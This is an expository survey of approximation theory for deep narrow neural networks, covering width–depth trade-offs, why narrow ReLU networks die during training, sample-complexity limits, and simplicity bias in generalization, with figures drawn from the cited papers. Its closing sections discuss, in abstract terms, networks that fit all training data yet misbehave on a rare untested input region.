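In the extreme case, the inputs are a finite list of points. Hernández and Zuazua's width-2 network fits N distinct points with M different labels exactly, in at most 2N + 4M − 1 layers. For 60,000 images in ten classes, that is at most 120,039 layers, whatever the number of pixels. For inputs of dimension n, the network has 8N + 12M + 2n − 4 parameters, or 481,684 if each image has 784 pixels. Width 1 is not enough for this task.

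The largest weight is at most a constant times

R·N + M + Y,

where R bounds the size of the inputs and Y the size of the labels. The constant depends on the smallest distance between two points, because the network has to separate even the closest pair.

The number of parameters is proportional to N, but here too a deep network can use fewer by packing information into its weights. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) cites earlier work showing that deep networks can memorize N points with roughly √N parameters, the same square root as in Yarotsky's theorem, while shallow ones need N.

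### A fixed number of neurons for every accuracy

With specially designed activations, neither the width nor the depth has to grow as ε shrinks; only the values of the weights change. In *Deep Network Approximation*, Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) use a continuous activation that is x/(1 + |x|) for x < 0 and, for x ≥ 0, a triangular wave that rises and falls between 0 and 1 with period 2. They prove that networks of width 36n(2n + 1), or 7,560 for ten inputs, with 11 hidden layers can approximate every continuous function on an n-dimensional cube uniformly to any accuracy.

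The proof starts from Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which reduces a function of n variables to functions of one variable. Maiti, Michelle and Yang (2024), in *Optimal Neural Network Approximation for High-Dimensional Continuous Functions*, use a version in which every continuous f on the unit cube has the form

f(x) = g(λ_1·h_1(x_1) + ⋯ + λ_n·h_1(x_n)) + ⋯ + g(λ_1·h_(2n+1)(x_1) + ⋯ + λ_n·h_(2n+1)(x_n)).

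The constants λ_j and the increasing functions h_i are the same for every f. Only g, a function of one variable, depends on f.

A network with width 36 and a fixed depth then approximates each one-variable function. It divides the interval into short numbered pieces, finds the number of the piece that contains the input, and converts that number to the right output. The last step is a table lookup, and a smaller error requires a larger table but no more neurons.

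The triangular wave T makes this possible. For example, a table might have two entries, 0.3 and 0.8, labelled 1 and √2. We want a single weight w that makes T(w) close to 0.3 and T(w·√2) close to 0.8. The values are 0.3 and 0.806 at w = 26.3, and 0.3 and 0.7995 at w = 1,518.3. Larger weights can bring them as close to the entries as desired. By a theorem of Kronecker, one weight can do the same for any finite table, provided that no label is a sum of rational multiples of the others. The curved part of the activation helps turn the piece numbers into suitable labels.

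The table is therefore stored in the digits of w. To fix K entries to within δ, w needs roughly K·log₂(1/δ) bits.

Maiti and colleagues reduce the number of non-zero parameters to 10,889n + 10,887, which is 119,777 for ten inputs. Their network runs the same small subnetworks repeatedly on different numbers. An ordinary feedforward network would need a separate copy for each use, and placing n copies of the part with width 36(2n + 1) side by side would bring the width back to 36n(2n + 1). Maiti and colleagues also show that some targets need width at least n, so the number of parameters must grow at least linearly with n.

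The counting bound shows how much each of these parameters must hold on average:

| Inputs n | Error | Bits needed in total | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.8 million | 82 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.8 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^11 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 8 × 10^69 | 7 × 10^63 |

In the second row, a single parameter takes up about 100 gigabytes. Shen and colleagues call this problem the "curse of memory" and note that a larger network can reduce the precision required. It is an open question how often the problem would arise for the functions people want to approximate in practice.

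Earlier constructions with a fixed number of neurons had other drawbacks. Maiorov and Pinkus found one in 1999, but Shen and colleagues describe its activation as hardly computable. Yarotsky's 2021 construction combines sine and arcsine, but has no explicit formula for how the network's size depends on n.

In an intermediate case, networks of floor and ReLU neurons with width of order N and depth of order L approximate targets with bounded slope with an error of order √n·N^(−√L). The number of inputs, n, no longer appears in the exponent, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the construction needs exponentially many samples of the target and an exponential amount of memory.

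### Trading width for depth

The exponential bounds apply to the hardest functions in a large class. A separate question is how much depth a narrow network needs to imitate a particular wide network of moderate size.

Lu, Pu and colleagues raised this question in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2017) and proved a lower bound. For every k ≥ n + 4, there is a ReLU network of width 2k² and depth 3 that networks of width at most k^(3/2) and depth at most k + 2 cannot approximate arbitrarily well if their weights are bounded. For k = 100, such networks of width 1,000 and depth 102 cannot always replace a network of width 20,000 and depth 3. But the narrower networks have only about a quarter as many weights, so the theorem doesn't show that a narrow network needs more weights than a wide one.

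Lu and colleagues also tried to approximate small random networks with narrower, deeper ones. The average squared error ranged from 0.0003 to 0.008. These tests had only one or two inputs, and the width fell modestly, from 18 to 16 neurons in the smallest case and from 50 to 34 in the largest. Lu and colleagues left open whether a polynomial increase in size is always enough.

Vardi and colleagues proved that a narrow network can approximate any ReLU network of width H and depth L with bounded weights, using about L times as many parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. The inputs must be drawn from a distribution with bounded density on an n-dimensional cube. For every positive ε and δ, a network of width max(5n, 10) is then within ε of the original with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs.

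In the proof, the narrow network packs all the outputs of a layer of the network it imitates into one number. To imitate a neuron in the next layer, it extracts these outputs one at a time, multiplies each by its weight and adds the result to a running total. It then packs the new neuron's output into a second number and moves on to the next neuron. The extra factor L arises because rounding errors can grow by a constant factor in each layer, so the number of digits per value has to grow in proportion to L.

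The construction increases the number of parameters moderately but the number of layers greatly, to order H²L² up to logarithmic factors. For a network with width 1,000 and depth 3, H²L² is 9 million. Packing the 1,000 values in one of its layers into a single number, at 20 bits per value, would take 20,000 bits, far more than any standard number format can hold.

Reducing the width to n + 2 increases the number of parameters by another factor of about n, and keeping the weights bounded increases it by a factor of about H·L. The probability δ affects only the size of the weights, because the errors occur in transition bands, and steeper ramps make these bands thinner. Vardi and colleagues also give a construction that imitates the original network exactly on every input. Its width is proportional to n + L, but its depth can grow like H^(L−1), so it is practical only when the original network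 is shallow.

Making a ReLU network shallow can increase its size exponentially, whereas making it narrow increases its size by at most a polynomial factor, as long as the width is at least a small multiple of n. Vardi and colleagues cite Telgarsky, who constructed functions that networks of constant width can compute with a depth of order k. Networks with a depth of order √k need exponentially many neurons to approximate these functions closely. Other authors found functions that a depth-3 network can compute with a number of parameters polynomial in n, but that require exponentially many at depth 2.

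## What happens when deep narrow networks are trained

A fixed-width theorem shows that good weights exist, but a training procedure has to find them from a random start. The standard procedure is gradient descent, which computes how the error on the training data changes with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Dommel and Wegner (2025), in *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks*, tested gradient descent on the target function used in the proof that width n is too narrow, the squared distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1/2.

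### Training at width n and width n + 1

With two inputs, Dommel and Wegner gave every hidden layer two ReLU neurons and used 1, 2 or 8 hidden layers. They trained ten networks of each depth on 7,668 grid points in the disc, making 50 passes through the data with Adam, a popular version of gradient descent. With five inputs they used width 5, up to 20 hidden layers and 100,000 random points. Training minimized the mean squared error, but they also recorded each network's largest error at any training point:

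| Inputs and width | Hidden layers | Best network | Average | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1274 | 0.1450 | 0.1940 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1262 | 0.1364 | 0.1602 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.1251 | 0.1313 | 0.1404 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1407 | 0.1602 | 0.1887 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1305 | 0.1520 | 0.1868 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.1715 | 0.1776 | 0.1824 |

The constant function 1/8 has a largest error of 0.125, and no trained network did better. Dommel and Wegner started from a proven lower bound of 1/16 and suggested, based on these runs, that the true minimum is 1/8, which the level-set argument proves. So with two inputs, the deeper networks reached about the smallest error that width 2 allows.

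They came close because they had become almost constant. Many of their neurons were *dead*, meaning they output zero for every input in the disc. Of the ten networks with one hidden layer, only one still had two active neurons after training. In the networks with eight hidden layers, every neuron's output was either zero on the whole disc or positive on all of it, so each network computed a constant or a single tilted plane.

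The two error measures can rank networks differently. The one network with two active neurons had the highest maximum error in its group, 0.194, but its mean squared error was 0.0036, lower than the 0.0045 of the network with the lowest maximum error.

Once a whole layer is dead, training can only adjust a constant. The constant with the lowest mean squared error is the average of the target over the ball, which is n/(4(n + 2)) for n inputs. For two inputs this is 1/8, which also minimizes the largest error. For five inputs both the constant and the largest error, which occurs at the centre of the ball, are about 0.179. The average of 0.1776 at 20 hidden layers is almost the same, and in most of those networks the last hidden layer had died completely.

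At width n + 1, any accuracy is possible with enough layers. Dommel and Wegner repeated the experiment at this width with 100 passes through the data. With two inputs, the best networks clearly beat the constant, but the average beat it only at eight hidden layers, and then barely. With five inputs, the average never beat it and was worst at 20 layers.

Eight hidden layers of width 3 can do much better. Let c be the centre of the disc and u_1, …, u_8 unit vectors in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. The largest of the constant 0.0214 and the eight affine functions

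0.765·u_j·(x − c) − 0.125

stays within about 0.022 of the target on the whole disc. Hanin's construction for convex functions takes one maximum per hidden layer, so it computes this function with exactly eight. Suitable weights therefore exist with an error nearly six times smaller than that of the average trained network.

### An earlier test on the unit disc

Lin and Jegelka ran a similar test in 2018 to motivate their theorem about residual networks. One class consisted of points in the unit disc, the other of points at distances between 2 and 3 from the origin. They trained plain ReLU networks of width 2 and residual networks with one neuron per block, with up to five hidden layers, and plotted each network's boundary between the classes. The plain networks' boundaries had roughly the same shape at every depth and never enclosed the disc. With two or more hidden layers, the residual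 networks' boundaries enclosed a bounded region, which came closer to the disc as depth increased.

Lin and Jegelka considered whether the plain networks had got stuck in training, but pointed instead to a theorem. The region of the plane where a width-2 ReLU network is positive has either zero or infinite area, so it cannot be a disc. The theorem still allows a nearly perfect classifier on the training region, because width 2 is enough for L^p approximation there. A deep enough plain network could confine its mistakes to a thin channel running from the disc out through the ring. Five layers may be too few for that, and the experiment does not show whether training would find such a channel in a deeper network.

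Ren and Lim later examined a residual network of width 2 trained on the same kind of task. Its residual branch had come close to 2·ReLU(−x), which gives |x| when added to x. Training by gradient descent had therefore produced the fold that separates a disc from a ring around it.

### Why narrow networks often start dead

Suppose that the initial weights are random, independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and that the added constants start at zero, as is common. Take one fixed non-zero input. Each neuron in the first layer receives a negative sum with probability 1/2, so all w neurons are inactive with probability 2^(−w). If at least one is active, the same calculation applies to the next layer. The input therefore gets through L hidden layers with probability

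(1 − 2^(−w))^L.

This is 0.10 for width 2 and eight hidden layers, 0.34 for width 3 at the same depth, and 0.73 for width 6 with 20 hidden layers.

Some inputs can get through when others do not, so the chance that a network is alive somewhere is higher than this. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, prove that at any fixed width it still falls to zero as the depth grows. They also turn the formula round. To start alive with probability at least p, it is enough to have width

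w = −log₂(1 − p^(1/L)).

The relocation network for ten inputs had width 12 and about 225 million layers. A randomly initialized ReLU network of that size carries a signal from a given input through to its output with probability below 10^(−23,000). With the same depth but width 31, the network's output would initially depend on its input at least 90% of the time, because the width needed grows only with the logarithm of the depth.

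In *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) trained ten-layer networks of width 2 to learn |x|, which two neurons compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In about 90% of runs, the trained network output a constant equal to the mean of the target. Changing the optimizer or the standard random initialization made no difference.

Training cannot repair a dead layer. By the chain rule, the derivative of the error with respect to an early weight is a sum of products, and each product includes a slope of the activation for every layer from that weight to the output. In a dead layer that slope is zero for every training input, so the gradient is zero for all weights in that layer and before it. The constants after the dead layer can still change, and they settle at values that give the constant output with the lowest error. For squared error, that output is the mean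 of the target. Lu and colleagues got the median when they used absolute error.

One can restart training from new random weights, but the number of restarts needed rises quickly with depth. At width 2 with eight hidden layers, about one random start in ten carries a given input's signal through to the output. With 80 hidden layers, it is about one in ten billion. *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which uses random samples of the data, fails to converge for ReLU networks if the depth is much larger than the width and the number of restarts does not grow fast enough. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) proves that both stochastic gradient descent and Adam fail to converge to the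 best possible weights in deep ReLU networks.

Neurons can also die during training. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) found that ReLU neurons in image classifiers were generally active less than half the time by the end of training if their layers had no skip connections. Activity tended to be lower in layers closer to the output. Their analysis of a single neuron shows that this can happen whatever the initial weights.

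### Gradients through steps

Relocation needs neurons that act like steps, and these cause a different problem. The steep sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) has slope k/4 at the jump and about k·e^(−k|x|) farther away. For k = 1,000, the slope is 250 at the jump and about 0.000002 at a distance of 0.02. The few inputs near the jump therefore produce very large gradients, and the rest produce almost none.

Gentler curves don't solve this when many are chained together. The standard sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a chain of 120 such neurons with weights of size 1 shrinks the gradient by a factor of at least 10^72. Repeating the map 2x² − x⁴ builds a step from small weights. After ten rounds, its slope is about 69 at the cut but below 10^(−40) at a starting input of 0.5.

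With an exact step, the gradient is zero even when moving the jump would help. In the example with four intervals, the output jumps from 0.4375 to 0.9375 at x = 0.25, where the target is 0.75. The upper level is closer to the target, so moving the jump to the left reduces the mean squared error, at a rate of

0.3125² − 0.1875² = 0.0625.

Gradient descent, however, computes a slope for each training input separately and averages the results. Moving the jump by a small enough amount doesn't change the output for any single input away from it, so the average slope is zero. The heights of the levels do receive gradients, so a network with step neurons can learn what value to output on each piece, but not where the pieces should begin and end.

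A *surrogate gradient* is a common way around this. The network still computes its output with the exact step, but training replaces the step's slope with that of a smooth curve. For this jump, a narrow symmetric curve rising from 0 to 1 gives almost exactly the correct rate. Inputs just to the left of the jump have error −0.3125 and those just to the right have error 0.1875. Weighting them equally gives an average of −0.0625, which the chain rule turns into the correct rate of 0.0625. When more layers of steps follow, the chain rule multiplies the substitute slopes together, and the result is generally not the true rate.

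### Better starting points and other activations

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improved weight initialization for deep and narrow feedforward neural network*, designed starting weights that map lists of mostly positive numbers to lists that are also mostly positive, so ReLU sets few of them to zero. They tested the weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using networks with 120 hidden layers that alternated between 10 and 6 neurons. After ten passes through the data, the ReLU network classified 86.7% of unseen digits correctly. With He initialization, a standard random choice for ReLU, it reached 11.3%, about the same as guessing. The hidden layers are far narrower than the 784 inputs, which is consistent with the minimum widths because those are for approximating every continuous function.

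The new starting weights did not help sigmoid networks. None of the eight initializations Lee and colleagues tried raised them above 11.3%, as expected if the gradients shrink at every layer.

Batch normalization shifts and rescales each neuron's weighted sums so that, at the start of training, they average zero over a batch of inputs. Unless the sums are all equal, some are positive, so the neuron cannot be dead for the whole batch. In ten-layer tests by Lu and colleagues, batch normalization let the networks avoid the collapse, and so did replacing ReLU with SELU. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, did not help. SELU was much less effective in the 120-layer networks of Lee and colleagues, where it reached 38.3% at best.

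Leaky ReLU prevents neurons from dying completely because it has slope α for negative inputs. The gradient can still become tiny, since passing back through ten successive neurons with negative inputs multiplies it by α^10, or 10^(−20) for α = 0.01. Width n is also still insufficient for uniform approximation with leaky ReLU.

Leaky ReLU has little advantage over ReLU when layers are wide. Ren and Lim trained image classifiers to tell deer from dogs, using layers no wider than the 3,072 inputs, and both activations reached 89.6% accuracy. GELU and two other non-monotone activations scored 90.1% to 90.8%, but this small advantage disappeared when the networks had skip connections.

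### What the width prevents and what training misses

No trained network of width n had a largest error below 1/8, and the limits on what such networks can represent fully explain this. Those limits do not explain the mean squared errors, which training was minimizing, because width n was enough for L^p approximation in these experiments. At width n + 1, only the number of layers limits how small either error can be.

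Ren and Lim show both effects in experiments with two interlocked rings. They thickened the rings, sampled 3,000 points from each and trained width-3 networks from 30 random starts per depth. The table gives the percentage of unseen points that the networks classified correctly.

| Depth | ReLU average | ReLU best | GELU average | GELU best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
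| 5 | 77.1 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 63.1 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 12 | 57.7 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 53.5 | 91.4 | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 90.1 |

The fall in the ReLU average to 50%, which is chance level, must come from training. A deeper network can compute every function a shallower one can, because its extra layers can copy their inputs.

The ceiling near 93% is harder to interpret. Ren and Lim attribute it to their theorem that no width-3 ReLU network can separate linked rings, but the theorem rules out only perfect separation. As with the disc, a deep enough ReLU network could confine its mistakes to a thin channel, though training evidently did not produce such a network. GELU networks can fold the rings apart without a channel, yet their average never rose much above 91%.

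Residual ReLU networks did far better on the same rings. At depths from 3 to 8 they averaged between 96.6% and 98.5%, and at every depth the best run reached 100%. Skip connections let the network fold space, but they also carry gradients past dead neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how much each effect contributed. On ten pairs of linked spheres in five dimensions, however, the best of 100 residual networks reached 85.4%, compared with 87.9% for plain ReLU.

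In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023) tested the effect of training in networks whose width was not an obstacle. They fitted curves such as x³ on [0, 1] with five hidden layers of width 4. About half of the networks that started from standard random weights died, and the best of 30 runs had a mean squared error of 2.1 × 10^(−5). They then started from weights that fold the interval once in every layer, as repeated tent functions do, and kept these folds in place during the first phase of training. The best error fell to 7.9 × 10^(−8), about 270 times lower. Across four curves, the improvement ranged from 25 to 890 times.

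Dead neurons account for only part of this gap. Another random initialization prevented most of the deaths but left the best error for x³ unchanged. Milkert and colleagues point out that a ReLU neuron adds a fold only if its input crosses zero somewhere. If it doesn't, a tiny change in the weights won't make it cross, so the gradient contains no information about how to create more folds.

These difficulties are most severe near the minimum width. The narrow networks that Lu, Pu and colleagues successfully trained to imitate wider ones had at least 16 neurons per layer. At width 16, a given layer is inactive for a given input in only one of 65,536 random starts.

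## What representability does and does not say about learned behaviour

A deep network that avoids the failures common at small widths and reaches zero training error may still not have learned the target function f. Even if some weights compute f, training yields f only if the data distinguish f from the other functions the network could compute, the optimizer finds weights that fit the data, and the resulting network stays close to f at inputs outside the data. Bernstein's MIT lecture slides, *Approximation Theory*, make a similar division into approximation, optimization and generalization, and universal approximation theorems deal only with the first.

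### Two networks that agree on all the data

The covering construction shows how little the training data may determine a network's behaviour elsewhere. With ten inputs and cubes of side 0.2, it uses about 9.8 million cubes. A million training points can occupy at most a million of them, so at least about 8.8 million are empty. Let network A be the relocation network for f, and let network B be identical except that it outputs 1,000 on one empty cube, so that the two agree at every training point.

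Networks A and B both have width 12 and the same depth, and they differ only in three readout weights. Raising the output at one location by Δ changes the slope on either side of it, so three consecutive weights change by Δ, −2Δ and Δ. The networks agree at every training point, so they have the same training error.

The example doesn't depend on step neurons. If we add a narrow pyramid to f inside the empty cube, the sum is another continuous function, and ReLU networks of width 11 can approximate it as closely as they can approximate f. A wider ReLU network can add the exception very cheaply. For a box with limits a_j and b_j in each coordinate, the expression

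ReLU(1 − [ReLU(a_1 − x_1) + ReLU(x_1 − b_1) + ⋯ + ReLU(a_n − x_n) + ReLU(x_n − b_n)]/δ)

is 1 in the box and 0 wherever some coordinate is more than δ outside its limits. This takes 2n neurons in one layer and one in the next, or 21 neurons for ten inputs.

A test set will usually miss the difference as well. If we draw 100,000 test inputs uniformly from the cube, the probability that at least one lands in the altered piece is about 1%.

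The same theorem guarantees that both networks exist, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If each empty cube can have the output 0 or 1, about 2^(8.8 million) networks fit the data equally well. The network that training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimizer and the data.

### Other universal families

Universality can't explain why neural networks in particular learn well, because many other families are universal too. Polynomials are universal, and so are lookup tables that divide the cube into cells and store one number for each. Bernstein adds Fourier series and Python programs. Sutherland remarks that some neural network and some enormous decision tree can both predict the next bit of a very smart human's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes.

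A lookup table with one cell for each of the 9.8 million cubes shows how a universal family can fail to learn. Training sets the values in cells that contain training points and leaves the rest at their starting values. If new inputs are spread evenly over the whole cube, about 90% of them get an output unrelated to f. Bernstein expects a similar result from training the networks in the constructive proofs. They would form rectangles over the training points, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would suppress the other rectangles.

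Universality rules out the usual guarantee that learning will succeed. Sutherland shows that a universal family, used for classification, can produce every pattern of labels on any finite set of points. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee a nearly optimal classifier for every source of data. ReLU networks of width n + 1 and unlimited depth form such a family. If the depth is fixed, the VC dimension is finite, but for large networks it is often too high for the guarantee to be useful.

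### How many samples a learner needs

Knowing that a small network can compute f does not remove the problem, as Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) showed in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. They considered functions that ReLU networks with W non-zero weights can approximate uniformly to within W^(−α), for every W, so a large α means that small networks are enough. N samples of such a function do not in general guarantee an error of order N^(−α), although the corresponding statement is true for classical approximation by polynomials.

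If neural networks with n inputs are allowed three or more layers, no method that uses N samples can guarantee a uniform error that shrinks faster than N^(−1/n), however large α is. With ten inputs, halving the guaranteed error therefore takes at least 1,024 times as many samples. If the depth may grow without limit, the guaranteed error doesn't shrink like any positive power of 1/N.

The gap is much smaller for L² error. With unlimited depth, the best guaranteed rate approaches N^(−1/2) as α grows, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples, however many inputs there are. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, later proved that the exponent for L^p error is at most 1/p + 1/n. With a hundred inputs and p = 2, this is 0.51, whereas the 2021 bound allowed up to 1.5 for networks of limited depth. They conclude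 that the obstacle is the amount of information in a finite sample, not the expressive power of the networks.

These rates don't give the number of samples for any particular error. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, proved an explicit bound. Suppose that f is a ReLU network with L layers, hidden layers of width 3n, and all weights between −c and c. To guarantee a uniform error of at most 1/1024, every method needs at least

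(2·c^L·(3n)^(L−2))^n

samples. With ten inputs, two hidden layers and c = 1, the network has only 1,291 weights, but the bound is 60^10, or about 6 × 10^17 samples.

Their proof uses the same idea as the two-network example. For any choice of N samples, some small cube contains none of them, so a network with a bump there has the same values at the samples as the zero function. Most of the proof establishes how tall a bump a small network can produce. Each layer can multiply the slope of the one before, so the possible height grows exponentially with depth. The bound still holds if each sample point is chosen using the values at earlier points. For L² error, however, a number of samples polynomial in n is enough, because a narrow bump has little volume.

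Berner and colleagues also saw the effect in training. When they fitted a network to 1,000 samples of a rapidly oscillating function of one variable, the average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as great. They then ran 8,640 experiments in which one network learned to imitate another with random weights. In a run with 100 samples, the largest error was about eleven times the average because the target had spikes between the sample points.

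The theorems describe the worst case, showing that every method does badly on some target. Berner and colleagues leave open whether this is typical, and they point out that knowing more about f may remove the difficulty.

Even with enough samples, a method may not find the weights in a reasonable time. Sutherland notes that minimizing the squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU neuron, so no known method minimizes it efficiently for every data set. Berner and colleagues also cite a result showing that, if certain conjectures in cryptography are true, no efficient method can learn all ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial size to a small squared error, even from exact samples.

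### The random-label experiments

Trained networks can memorize in practice, so an inability to memorize does not explain their success. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, so that there was no relation between images and labels to learn. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly. When the same networks were trained on the true labels, they also classified new images well.

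So weights that merely memorize exist, and gradient descent can reach them. A lack of capacity to memorize therefore cannot explain the good results with true labels. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks without three common safeguards against overfitting (weight decay, dropout and altered copies of the training images), and accuracy on new images fell only slightly.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why classical bounds do not help with networks that fit noisy data perfectly. If 10% of the labels are unpredictable noise, even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of new inputs. A network with zero training error therefore has a gap of at least ten percentage points between training and test error, and no valid bound on the gap can be smaller, however much data there is.

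### Which functions training favours

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a case small enough to analyse in detail. Their target functions take seven bits and return one, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The networks had ten layers with a hidden width of 40, which is enough to compute all these functions. The researchers trained each network on 64 inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random gives a test score no better than chance.

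Mingard and colleagues estimated a function's complexity, K, by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which exploits repeated patterns. They then drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded which function each set produced. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), so a simple function was far more likely to appear than a complex one.

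In tanh networks, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias towards simple functions without changing the set of functions the network can compute. Trained networks did well on simple targets when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, but much worse when it was 8. Both versions did poorly on very complex targets. Since both could represent every target, the difference in their results must come from their bias towards some functions over others.

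Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, and this preference was still too weak to cancel that growth. At a standard deviation of 1, the preference cancelled it almost exactly, so random weights gave nearly every level of complexity about equally often.

It is less clear how much gradient descent itself contributes. The *volume hypothesis* is that, among the weights that fit the data, those that generalize well take up more of the space than those that don't. If so, one could do about as well by drawing random weights until some fit, a procedure called Guess & Check. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes early experiments on very simple tasks in which Guess & Check worked about as well as gradient descent.

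*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that Guess & Check generalizes worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates how often each combination of training and test accuracy occurs among the possible weights of binary networks. The advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, which may explain why earlier experiments with different amounts of data disagreed. A strong preference for simple functions isn't always an advantage, because random weights in very deep and narrow ReLU networks usually give a constant function.

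The amount of data also affects which function a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Besides the shape of the digit, the images contained two other clues. The colour of the digit was easy to use but unreliable. A watermark at the edge of the image could be highly predictive, but using it meant memorizing a bank of arbitrary patterns. Marty and colleagues predicted that a network would use the clue with the smallest value of

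L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of excess bits per example needed to encode the labels with that rule. To take made-up numbers, a rule with L = 1,000 and D = 0.5 ties with a rule with L = 5,000 and D = 0.1 at 10,000 examples. With fewer examples the simpler rule wins, and with more examples the more accurate one does.

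The networks switched from one clue to another close to the predicted points, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed values. When colour competed with shape, networks used colour after training on small datasets and shape after training on larger ones. When shape competed with the watermark, they relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark as the data grew. More data can therefore make a network more or less reliable in new conditions.

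The prediction is less independent of the result than the correlation suggests, because Marty and colleagues estimate L from how quickly a network learns the rule when the other clues carry no information. In their experiments, "simple" therefore means "quick for this kind of network to learn".

### Does simplicity explain generalization?

A large network can fit the same data in many ways. One argument for expecting a trained network to generalize is that training tends to find a simple fit, which is likely to be right about new inputs if the data come from a simple pattern. This could also explain why larger networks often generalize better, since a larger family of functions may contain a simpler one that fits the data.

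In linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent starting from zero provably finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. With the single example x = (1, 2) and target value 5, the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit. Every gradient step points along (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2), where the sum of squares is 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0).

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such preferences exist but argue that the explanation is incomplete. Classical theory connects generalization to the capacity of a family of functions, and its guarantee for a small family holds even if every member is complicated. The newer explanation relies on the simplicity of the individual function that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting such simplicity to generalization.

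Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a function, so a different language can change which of two functions is simpler. Even the number of parameters can be a misleading measure, since the functions sin(αx) have a single parameter α but have infinite VC dimension when used as classifiers.

PAC-Bayes compression bounds are the closest results to the missing theorem. They apply to individual networks and can give informative numbers. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data are highly compressible, which is again an assumption about the data. Mingard and colleagues likewise attribute success to both a bias towards simplicity and structured data. Their experiment is good evidence that the bias helps when the target is simple, but it doesn't explain why so many real targets would be simple in the sense that suits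 neural networks.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found tasks where the preference for simple functions does harm. They learned the activation function as a piecewise linear function with about 50 adjustable points, chosen for accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the learned activations were hardly better than ReLU, and searches that started from ReLU ended near GELU.

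They then trained networks to output the class number of the same images as a quantity, so that an image of a 7 should give the number 7. The learned activations did clearly better on this task and led to more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned activations closed the gap.

Every continuous activation made of straight pieces, except a single straight line, meets the conditions of Kidger and Lyons's theorem. Networks with these activations are therefore all universal at width n + m + 1, so universality cannot explain the differences between them.

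### What does follow for trained networks

A lower bound on the error holds for every choice of weights, so it holds for the weights that training produces. For example, at width n with a continuous monotone activation, no data set or optimizer can produce a classifier that separates a point from a whole sphere around it. The bound doesn't show where the mistakes will be, and they may affect very few inputs. It also applies only to networks that meet the theorem's conditions, and a network with GELU does not meet them.

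Upper bounds can refute claims that an architecture cannot produce some behaviour. For example, the formula with 2n + 1 neurons shows that a ReLU network with that much spare capacity can behave well on all ordinary inputs and badly on one rare pattern. In a narrow network that keeps its input, the bump that Lu, Pu and colleagues constructed produces the same behaviour with 4n + 1 layers of width n + 4. For ten inputs, that is 41 layers of width 14. A given network may still have too few layers to spare, since the theorems only guarantee that some depth is enough.

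The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some choice of weights approximates any given continuous function, harmful or harmless. Because this guarantee applies equally to all of them, it is not evidence that a trained network is likely to behave harmfully.

A preference for simplicity also doesn't settle whether the network has an exception on some empty cube. It takes about 23 bits to name one cube out of 9.8 million. If probability falls like 2^(−K), a network with an exception on one particular cube is about ten million times less likely than a network with no exception. But there are nearly nine million empty cubes, so the probability of an exception on at least one of them is not negligible if we ignore the bits needed to describe the exception itself. Mingard and colleagues found the same cancellation. Nobody has measured these probabilities in a trained network of this kind.

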